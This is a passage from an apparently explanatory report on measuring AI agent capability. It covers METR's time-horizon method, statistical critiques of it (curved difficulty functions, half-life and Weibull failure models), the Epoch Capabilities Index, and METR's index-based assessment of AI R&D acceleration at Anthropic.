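Expressing an ability score in an outside unit is called anchoring. Nguyen and Fithian cite an example that predates METR's, the Lexile Framework for Reading. Idaho State Department of Education's *The Lexile® Framework for Reading* explains that the framework puts readers and texts on the same scale. A child and a book can both measure 850L, and teachers use this to find books at the right level.

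Lexile's developers calculate how hard a text is from the length of its sentences and how common its words are. To find the formula, they gave test questions to about 3,000 students. Its predicted difficulties correlated at 0.97 with the measured ones, after statistical corrections. They then set the scale by placing children's first reading books at 200 and an encyclopedia at 1,200, much as Celsius uses the freezing and boiling points of water. A reader should understand about 75 percent of a text whose measure equals their own, whereas METR matches agents to tasks at 50 percent success.

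The main advantage of this approach is that a publisher can rate a new book without testing it on any children. Similarly, METR can rate a task that no agent has attempted or that every agent has failed.

Sentence length and human time are only signs of difficulty. Cutting a long sentence into short ones can make a passage harder to follow by removing the words that connect its ideas. Lexile's formula also failed on poetry, recipes and menus, so its developers restricted it to continuous prose. A formula for task difficulty may likewise work for software but fail for other kinds of work.

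Lexile's developers fitted their formula to measured difficulties before relying on it. METR assumes from the start that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Checking that assumption requires estimating task difficulties from agents' results and comparing them with the human times.

### Estimating the difficulties first

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, did this with a two-parameter model. They combined AI models' results on METR's original 170 tasks with results on four other benchmarks and estimated every task's difficulty without using human times. When they plotted the difficulties of METR's tasks against the logarithms of their human times, a straight line fitted well (R² = 0.81). Each extra point of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

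The same line can convert a model's ability into a time horizon, or estimate how long people would need for tasks that nobody has timed. Liu and colleagues found that the best models' time horizons doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. They present this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because the conversion to minutes relies on METR's human times, and any errors in those times would carry over.

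The conversion also depends on which variable the fitted line predicts. Liu and colleagues predicted human time from difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian recommend predicting difficulty from human time and then inverting the line. Because the points don't all lie exactly on a line (R² is 0.81), the inverted line is about 23 percent steeper. Using it would shorten the doubling time from six months to about five.

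If no model can solve a task, the models' results show that it is hard but not how hard. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out when they analysed Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. For the hardest tasks, which matter most for measuring the best agents, human time may be the only available guide to difficulty.

### A typical task or the average over all tasks

Even with an R² of 0.81, tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis posted on LessWrong, Jonas Moss (2026) modeled a task's difficulty as depending on its human time plus a random amount specific to that task. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for agents as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

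This makes "80 percent success on one-hour tasks" ambiguous. It could mean that the agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task of typical difficulty, or that its average success rate over all one-hour tasks is 80 percent.

The agent in the earlier worked example has a time horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Suppose half of all tasks are as hard for it as typical tasks four times as long, and the other half are as easy as typical tasks a quarter as long.

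| Human time | Chance on a typical task | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 29% |

The 50 percent time horizon is two hours by either definition. The 80 percent horizon is 24 minutes for typical tasks but 15 minutes for the average over all tasks. The agent is already likely to succeed on short tasks, so a harder task lowers its chance of success much more than an easier one raises it.

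In Moss's model the gap was much larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent time horizon was 21 minutes for typical tasks and 48 seconds for the average over all tasks. METR had published about 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR's figure was close to the typical one, but that users should care about the average because they rarely know in advance whether a task is unusually hard. If so, METR's 80 percent time horizons were roughly ten times too long.

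Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's method is closer to the average. METR fits the curve to all runs on all tasks, so its prediction for one-hour tasks reflects the hard ones as well as the easy ones. It never calculates a typical difficulty for a given length. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed with Kwa and added that the variation in difficulty makes METR's curve flatter. Moss conceded that METR's method does not give the typical figure, but still doubted that it gives the average.

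Kwa and Barry seem to be right about this. A curve fitted to passes and failures at each task length estimates the average success rate at that length, as long as the curve is flexible enough to follow the data. A model like Moss's needs an extra step to calculate this average only because it separates out the variation between tasks.

That settles what METR is trying to estimate, but the estimates still disagree. Kwa compared the figures for the newest model in Moss's data, which Kwa thought was Claude Opus 4.5. METR put its 80 percent time horizon at 42 minutes, while Moss put it at about 110 minutes for typical tasks and five minutes for the average. Barry's similar statistical model, which also used the average, gave recent AI models 80 percent time horizons about twice as long as METR's.

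Barry suspected that the difference came from errors in the human times. If a task recorded as one hour really takes five, agents will fail it more often than expected, and it will appear unusually hard for its length in Moss's model. Moss included tasks whose times METR had only estimated, while Barry used only tasks with measured times, because estimates are especially prone to error. By Barry's account, only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times.

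Moss agreed that this could explain the short averages, and had already warned in the post that treating human times as exact might exaggerate the gap. The ten-fold figure is therefore probably too large. But the disagreement still makes 80 percent time horizons much less certain than 50 percent ones, for which the two definitions agree.

### Letting difficulty depart from a straight line

Like METR, both Moss and Liu et al. assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption in their 2026 re-analysis of METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1.

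They started from the version of METR's formula with one slope for all agents, which Barry had found to predict best. They write it like this:

p = σ(α − β log₂ t)

Here α is the agent's ability, β is the shared slope, and t is the human time in minutes. The chance of success is 50 percent when α = β log₂ t, so the logarithm of the time horizon is α/β.

Their Model 1 replaces the straight line with a curve, f, which converts human time into difficulty:

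p = σ(α − β f(log₂ t))

They fit a single f for all agents, using a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, that can rise or stay level but never fall. Barry had already tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each agent, and these did not predict better than the shared-slope formula. Pooling the agents gives far more data for estimating a single curve.

Model 2 also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Moss's model does. A task's difficulty has three parts: the value of f for its human time, a random amount shared by all tasks in its family, and a random amount of its own. The size of the random amounts can vary with task length. This breakdown of difficulty replaces METR's rule of giving less weight to tasks from large families.

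Model 2 also accounts for how an agent's runs on the same task usually end the same way. It includes a parameter for how strongly the runs agree, so six passes on one task count for less than six independent results. Nguyen and Fithian get the success curve by averaging over the possible difficulties of a new task of a given length from a new family.

### Predicting results on unseen tasks

A more flexible curve always fits the data used to build it at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian, like Barry, tested their models on task families they had held back. They divided the families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four.

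They scored the predictions in four ways. Two are standard measures of how far the predicted probabilities are from actual passes and failures. The other two test the 50 and 80 percent time horizons directly, by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the time horizon and successes on longer ones. They calculated each score with three different weightings of the task families, which made 12 comparisons.

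The shared-slope formula beat METR's version in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and Models 1 and 2 beat the shared-slope formula in all 12. This is good evidence that the curve describes something real, although the results for most individual agents are too uncertain to show an improvement.

Most of the improvement came from agents with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For six of these, the new estimates differ substantially from the old ones, and some fall outside METR's original 95 percent confidence intervals. For the strongest agents, the two models and the shared-slope formula give nearly the same curve, so curvature in f has little effect on the latest time horizons. The shared slope affects them more, as Barry's result for Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

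### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted f is close to a straight line for most task lengths, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes people half an hour is hardly more difficult for an agent than one that takes them two minutes. Tasks in this range still differ in difficulty, but human time is a poor predictor of which ones are harder for agents.

Nguyen and Fithian compare the steepness of f with that of a line on which human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty. Human time does well by this standard over the whole suite, but not in the flat stretch.

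This makes time horizons in that range very sensitive to small changes in ability. Suppose each doubling of human time normally adds one point of difficulty, but going from 2 to 30 minutes, nearly four doublings, adds only one point. Gaining one point of ability would then raise an agent's time horizon from 2 minutes to 30, and gaining another would raise it only to one hour. The same multiple on METR's chart can therefore represent different gains in ability.

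A second chart shows the same pattern, using the success rates Nguyen and Fithian predicted for each agent on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The rates for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are almost the same. An agent with a 15-minute time horizon is also only slightly better than one with a 4-minute time horizon at tasks of the other lengths.

They do not explain why f is flat here. One possible reason is that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues' baseliners spent much of their time reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer. That time makes a task longer without making it harder for an agent.

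The two charts are meant as checks on construct validity, that is, whether a time horizon measures the capability people take it to measure. Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for this:

- The tasks represent the real work that people care about.
- One ability number per agent and one difficulty number per task are enough to describe the results.
- Human time means the same thing for every task, and is measured well.
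- Human time predicts difficulty.
- Human time relates to difficulty in the same way at every length, or the analysis allows for the differences.

They assume the first three and test only the last two, so even a perfectly straight f would not prove that time horizons measure what matters in real software work.

### Ability or time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published time horizons with Model 2's ability scores before converting those scores into minutes. Ability scores have no unit, so they first rescaled them, choosing two constants to match the logarithms of METR's time horizons as closely as possible. The match was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly closer than the match between METR's time horizons and Model 2's own.

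The reason lies in the conversion from ability to time horizon. In the shared-slope formula, the logarithm of the time horizon is α/β. Model 2 divides the ability by the slope and then inverts f to find the human time with that difficulty. Inverting f stretches out the time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, where f is nearly flat. METR's formula has no such step because it assumes a straight line.

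An agent's estimated ability depends on its results on all the tasks, and the flat stretch covers only some of them. A straight line is therefore good enough for estimating the agent's overall ability, even though it gives the wrong task lengths for a 50% success rate. METR's figure may be a better measure of ability than of time horizon.

The match is partly a result of how the two measures are calculated. When all agents have the same slope and attempt the same tasks, a time horizon depends only on the agent's weighted total of passes, just as a Rasch ability depends on the number of passes. Both measures must then rank the agents in the same order. This is not exactly true of the figures Nguyen and Fithian compared, because METR fits separate slopes and Model 2 has extra terms, but broad agreement is still unsurprising.

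The gaps between agents match as well, because f is fairly straight overall. The arithmetic does not guarantee this, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that the gaps would not have matched if f had been more strongly curved.

For an agent with a published time horizon of a few minutes, its position relative to other agents is therefore more trustworthy than the number of minutes. The chart may correctly show that one model is more capable than another but misstate the task length at which either would succeed half the time. All three curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents, so the flat stretch gives no particular reason to doubt their published times.

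The steady growth on METR's chart does not depend on settling this. Neither METR's formula nor Nguyen and Fithian's models use release dates, so the exponential trend is a finding rather than an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the trend.

They suggest plotting the ability scores themselves when there is reason to doubt the time horizons. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index already reports scores of this kind, which aren't expressed in an outside unit such as minutes. Such scores avoid claims about minutes that the data may not support, but they are harder to understand than METR's chart, because few people could say what an improvement from 1.3 to 2.1 would let an agent do.

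Anchoring gets harder as agents outgrow the task suite. An agent's ability can be estimated as long as it still fails some tasks, but converting a very high ability into hours requires knowing how difficult very long tasks are. Time Horizon 1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect f to stay straight beyond that point. It could flatten again, so that a small improvement in ability would add days to a time horizon, or steepen, so that a large improvement would add only a few hours. A formula that assumes a straight line would give the same time horizon in both cases.

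## The view that a horizon reflects a constant rate of failure

METR's success curve describes how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. A sixteen-hour task could consist of two eight-hour jobs, so it isn't obvious why an agent that can do one would struggle to do both. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) suggested that a long task is a chain of steps, and that for each minute the task would take a human, the agent runs a fixed risk of making an error that ruins the whole task.

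### From a chain of steps to a half-life

Suppose an agent gets through each minute's worth of human work with probability s, regardless of what happened before. To complete a task of t minutes it has to succeed t times in a row:

p = s^t

The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. This means that s^h = 1/2, so s = 2^(−1/h), and:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with h as the half-life, though here h is measured in the time a human would take to do the task. An agent with a two-hour time horizon has a 0.58 percent chance of a fatal error per minute of human work. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work.

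We don't have to identify a task's steps or make them equal, because an hour-long task has the same chance of success whether we treat it as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces. The agent's past progress does not matter either. Halfway through a four-hour task, it has the same chance of finishing as it would at the start of a two-hour task.

A fatal error could be a random slip, which might not happen on a second attempt, or a step the agent does not know how to do. If the cause is usually a missing skill, human time matters because it roughly measures how many subtasks a task contains. Suppose an agent cannot do 2 percent of the subtasks that come up in software work, and each task is a random selection of subtasks. The agent can then do every subtask in about half of all tasks with 34 subtasks. If it learns to do half of the subtasks it was missing, the task length at which it has this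 success rate roughly doubles, to 69 subtasks.

Random slips and missing skills both make average success fall exponentially with task length, but they lead to different results when the agent repeats a task. If GPT-5 had one failure rate for all tasks and failed only through random slips, six runs on a task of 90 minutes to three hours would all end the same way only 3 to 7 percent of the time. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two thirds of such tasks, so random slips at a single rate cannot be the whole explanation.

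### Predictions at other success rates

The formula gives the time horizon at any success rate q as h × log q / log 0.5. If time horizons double every seven months, each of the other horizons in the table reaches a given length some time after the 50 percent horizon does. The last column shows Ord's rounded estimates of that delay.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% time horizon | If that is two hours | Delay |
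|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 39 minutes | 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 18 minutes | 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 1 minute 44 seconds | 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 10 seconds | 6 years |

With a two-hour half-life, an agent completes 84 percent of 30-minute tasks and 6 percent of eight-hour tasks. METR's logistic curve for the same time horizon, with the slope of 0.6 per doubling used earlier, gives 77 percent and 23 percent. The half-life model predicts more success on short tasks and much less on long ones.

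Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. These curves fitted some agents better than METR's did and others worse. He judged the fit about as good overall, though he did no formal comparison, and preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two.

The half-life model predicts that an agent's 80 percent time horizon will be about three times shorter than its 50 percent time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80 percent horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons across their agents.

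Errors in the human times make 80 percent time horizons too short, which could explain some of this gap. Alexander Barry's corrected figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in the note for METR, suggest that these errors do not explain all of it. The corrected 80 percent time horizon was still five to six times shorter than the 50 percent one with four different curves, although the correction is very uncertain.

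### A failure rate that falls during a task

The Weibull curve, one of the alternatives that Barry tested, adds one number to the half-life formula:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The number k is called the shape. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is above 1, the failure rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls, so an agent that has survived the start of a task becomes less likely to fail. With a two-hour time horizon and a shape of 0.6, half of all attempts survive the first two hours' worth of work, and 70 percent of those survive the next two, compared with 50 percent if the failure rate were constant.

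Hamilton (2026) fitted this curve to METR's data and found a shape below 1 for every model. The best models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, while METR's human baseliners had a shape of about 0.37. The finding that the 80 percent time horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50 percent one corresponds to a shape between 0.82 and 0.63, which is consistent with the estimates for the best models. More capable models had lower failure rates overall, but their shapes were no closer to the human one.

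Here are the curves for a 50 percent time horizon of two hours:

| Human time | Half-life | METR's logistic curve | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Weibull, shape 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 77% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 65% | 63% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 23% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 14% | 9% | 22% |

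The logistic curve and the Weibull curve with shape 0.6 are within three percentage points of each other from 30 minutes to eight hours, which helps explain why Hamilton could not tell which was right. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. Hamilton warns that the estimates rest on limited data, particularly for early models that failed nearly everything.

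Ord changed his mind after seeing these results, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate. He was persuaded because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable parameter always fits at least as well.

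Ord was still puzzled by the result for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50 percent time horizon but an ordinary 80 percent one. A more human-like shape would produce that combination, but Hamilton's fit gave the model a shape like other models' and an overall failure rate like that of humans. Ord suspected noise in the data.

### Mixtures of easy and hard tasks

A shape below 1 can arise even if the failure rate stays constant during every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and five hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 82 percent at 30 minutes, 50 percent at two hours, 32 percent at four hours and 17 percent at eight hours. Half of all attempts survive the first two hours, and 63 percent of those survive the next two, so the failure rate across all attempts falls. It falls because three quarters of the attempts still going after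 two hours are on the easier tasks, where the failure rate was lower from the start.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examined when a logistic curve can distinguish between the explanations. If an agent's 80 percent time horizon on the curve is less than a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, exactly the same curve could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, from tasks on which the rate falls, or from tasks on which it rises. Most of METR's agents meet this condition, so Hamilton's result was a weaker reason to give up the constant rate than Ord took it to be.

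Repeated runs on the same task provide more evidence about whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, succeeding in two runs of a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding in one run of a two-hour task with the same failure rate. If the rate falls during a task, succeeding twice at the one-hour task is harder, because the agent has to get through the riskier early part twice.

Zhao made this comparison with METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling rate. Among the ten agents in Time Horizon 1.1 with time horizons of at least 100 minutes, nine showed signs of a rising rate. None of the ten showed such signs when Zhao used only tasks that baseliners had completed under timed conditions, so the evidence for a rising rate is fragile.

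The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chains ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chains continued to 48 steps. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop on longer chains.

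If METR's longer tasks are also harder from the first step, the failure rate could appear to rise in METR's results even though it is constant within each task. Chains of arithmetic are very different from software projects, and nobody has yet run the same test on METR's tasks.

### Recovering from mistakes

In Ord's chain, one failed step ends the task, and he took the good fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But METR designed very few of its tasks to punish single mistakes, and agents have become better at fixing them. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. In another run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put some code in the wrong place, failed several times to repair the file, and finally rewrote the whole file correctly.

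Hamilton suggests that the shape parameter is lower for humans because people are better at correcting errors. But recovery alone does not make the failure rate fall over the course of a task. An agent that fixes nine out of ten errors, whenever they happen, makes fatal errors a tenth as often, so its time horizon is ten times as long, but its failure rate is still constant. For the rate to fall, the agent would have to get better at recovering as the task went on, or the most dangerous errors, such as misunderstanding the instructions, would have to come early.

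*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which an agent has a 3 percent chance of making an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance of ruining the task at each later step. Survival over many steps then depends mainly on how often the agent recovers from its errors. In this model, the failure rate of an agent that starts without errors rises, at least at first, because an error takes time to ruin the task.

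Measurements outside METR's suite are mixed. In *Beyond pass@1*, a 2026 study of ten models, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 percent of short tasks and 22 percent of tasks four times as long. A constant failure rate would predict 33 percent on the longer tasks. The study attributes the difference to agents' tendency to persist in an error once they have made it. Yet the average for all ten models fell less than a constant rate would predict, from 76 percent on the short tasks to 51 percent on the longer ones, rather than to roughly 34 percent. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors that add up step by step "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

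### How far to trust the human curve

Ord noticed that human success falls more slowly with task length than it would with a constant half-life. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which would imply success rates of 25 percent at three hours and less than 1 percent at 12 hours. Their success rate at 12 hours was still above 20 percent. If people's success does decline more slowly than that of current agents, the agents may lack something important, such as the ability to repair an earlier failure.

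The data are too weak to establish this. Each agent has its own curve, but the human curve combines people of different abilities. Ord pointed out that such a mixture would fall more slowly than an exponential even if every person had a constant failure rate. People also abandoned some attempts because of METR's payment scheme, and these failures are weak evidence of how people cope with long tasks. If they are also common on medium-length tasks, they flatten the curve. Hamilton's estimate of 0.37 for the human shape parameter comes from the same data, so it does not independently confirm Ord's observation.

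### What a half-life would explain

If the failure rate were constant, a time horizon would have a simple cause, and one number would be enough to predict an agent's success rate at every task length. Such predictions would be most useful at high success rates, which METR cannot measure directly, but there they depend heavily on the choice of curve. For an agent with a two-hour time horizon, the 99 percent time horizon is 1 minute 44 seconds if the failure rate is constant, about 36 seconds with the logistic curve in the table, and about 6 seconds with a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6. Ord mentions a case in which the Weibull figure is a twentieth of the logistic one, and concludes that 99 percent time horizons are deeply uncertain.

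The model could also explain why 50 and 80 percent time horizons have grown at the same pace, since halving the failure rate throughout a task doubles the time horizon at every success rate. But Ord pointed out that this is true whether or not the rate is constant, so the matching growth does not favour a half-life over a Weibull curve. The model also does not explain why the failure rate should have halved about every seven months.

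It is also unclear why every minute of human work should carry the same risk of failure. An agent with a half-life of 30 minutes should complete 95 percent of two-minute tasks and 50 percent of 30-minute tasks. A constant risk per minute therefore cannot explain why Nguyen and Fithian found a flat success rate between those two lengths, unless the human times for those tasks are misleading.

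## The case for other summary measures

Every task in a time-horizon suite needs a human completion time, and most of these times in METR's November 2026 suite are estimates. Some other measures of AI progress do not require timing people, and others stay closer to paid work, but none of them can be read directly as a task length.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in late 2025 to follow AI progress for longer than any single benchmark lasts. It combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks of very different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

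score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is the benchmark's slope. It is high when all the questions are about equally hard, so that scores climb quickly from near 0 to near 100 percent, and low when the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.
- σ is the logistic function, as in METR's formula.

This is the two-parameter model from test theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it.

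The formula makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose three models have these scores on two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

If X has a difficulty of 0, model A has a capability of 0 and model B a capability of 2. B scores 27 percent on Y, which puts it one unit below Y's difficulty, so Y's difficulty is 3. Model C's capability is one unit above that, at 4. C is four units more capable than A, and the formula predicts that A would score about 5 percent on Y and C about 98 percent on X.

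The comparison between A and C depends on B. If B had seen some of X's answers in training and would otherwise have scored only 73 percent, its capability would be 1, and C's would be 3 instead of 4. Ho and colleagues therefore left out any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That covers only a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, so many comparisons are indirect, like this one.

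#### Fixing the scale

As in the Rasch model, the results do not determine where zero falls on the scale. They also do not determine the size of its units, because halving every capability and difficulty and doubling the slopes would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

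The public version, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, with no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, although this depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

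Researchers can produce these figures without timing how long people take. A benchmark needs only questions and a way to score answers, and the fit can use results that developers and other researchers have already published. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the ECI can combine so many benchmarks because it does not tie capability to an outside unit.

#### Converting capability into hours

Ho and colleagues tried to give their scale a meaning by matching it to METR's. Using about 60 percent of the models with published time horizons, they fitted this conversion, with h in minutes:

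h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The conversion gives GPT-4 a time horizon of just under 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours, compared with METR's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On held-out models, it predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning that guessing the average would have worked better. This is surprising for a coding benchmark, since METR's suite is mostly software.

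The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Time horizons should double about every four months at that rate, according to the conversion formula. Growth at that pace from GPT-5 in August 2025 would give a time horizon of about 27 hours in September 2026. Faisal reported about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra that month, which is reasonably close given that METR had changed its task suite.

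A converted time horizon is still a guess about tasks the model hasn't attempted, and any errors in METR's human times carry over to it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared converted figures with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80 percent success, the converted time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a reason not to treat a converted figure as a forecast for ordinary research work, but it is not evidence that the ECI ranks models wrongly.

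#### How well one number works

The ECI agrees closely with other indices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a study of how quickly AI models lose their market value, built its own index from a different set of benchmarks, and that index had a correlation of 0.95 with the ECI across 118 model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of the models used in academic papers, repeated its analysis with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and its first two results were in the same direction as with the ECI.

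That agreement shows that the choice of benchmarks matters little, but all these indices would be wrong if developers trained their models to do well on benchmarks in general. Epoch AI accepts that this can inflate scores. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more. If so, the gap between open and proprietary models is larger than the index shows. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

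A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with an overall score (ECI) of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 160.

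Like time horizons, the index is least precise at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them. Small differences between nearly perfect scores also imply large differences in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 98 to 99 percent corresponds to 0.7 units of capability, more than a year of progress at the rate they measured. One or two faulty questions could create or hide a difference that large. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks, as METR needs longer tasks.

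Adding new results can also shift the scores of old models slightly. On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it estimates the index. Emilia Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-founded estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Barry, who earlier tested the curve in METR's calculation, now leads Epoch AI's work on the index.

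### How METR used an index to assess Anthropic

METR used a version of the ECI to investigate whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI, which includes models it has not released. Time Horizon 1.1 would have been poorly suited to this investigation because METR considers its figures above 16 hours unreliable.

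METR compared the slope of AECI scores before and after October 2025. The units are arbitrary, but they do not affect the ratio of the two slopes, since rescaling would change both by the same factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

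The estimate depends heavily on which models METR includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's latest internal models. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

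The shape of the trend is also uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. The remaining points fit a sudden jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump from building a bigger model need not happen again, whereas a steeper slope would keep moving the company further above its old trend.

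METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It did not base this judgment on the index alone, but most of the other evidence is secret because METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with a majority of the most informative material redacted. Outsiders can therefore check the AECI argument much more easily than the rest.

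The new slope also shows how fragile the conversion to hours is. When the ECI launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the recent AECI trend, which dprkay puts at 29 points a year, would mean a doubling about every two months, while Faisal reported 3.6 months. The two figures may not conflict, since they cover different models and AECI points may not equal ECI points, but the old conversion rate is not safe to use for the newest models.

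Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in several measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. It found an acceleration in three measures that lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily train their models. It found none in WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test without outside tools, but that test had too few early results to rule one out.

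### METR's MCI

In its update of 20 November 2026, METR uses a second measure of its own, the MCI, alongside time horizons. Kinniment and colleagues describe the statistical model behind the MCI in one appendix and diagnose problems with time horizons in another.

The title of their update says that capabilities are getting harder to measure, and the estimated human times in the new task suite show why a second measure is useful. If the estimates for the longest tasks are all too high, every strong agent's time horizon will be too long. A score based only on which tasks agents complete, like the abilities that Liu and colleagues estimated before converting them into minutes, would not be affected. It could still rank the newest agents when nobody knows whether a task would take a person two weeks or five.

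### Averages of benchmark scores

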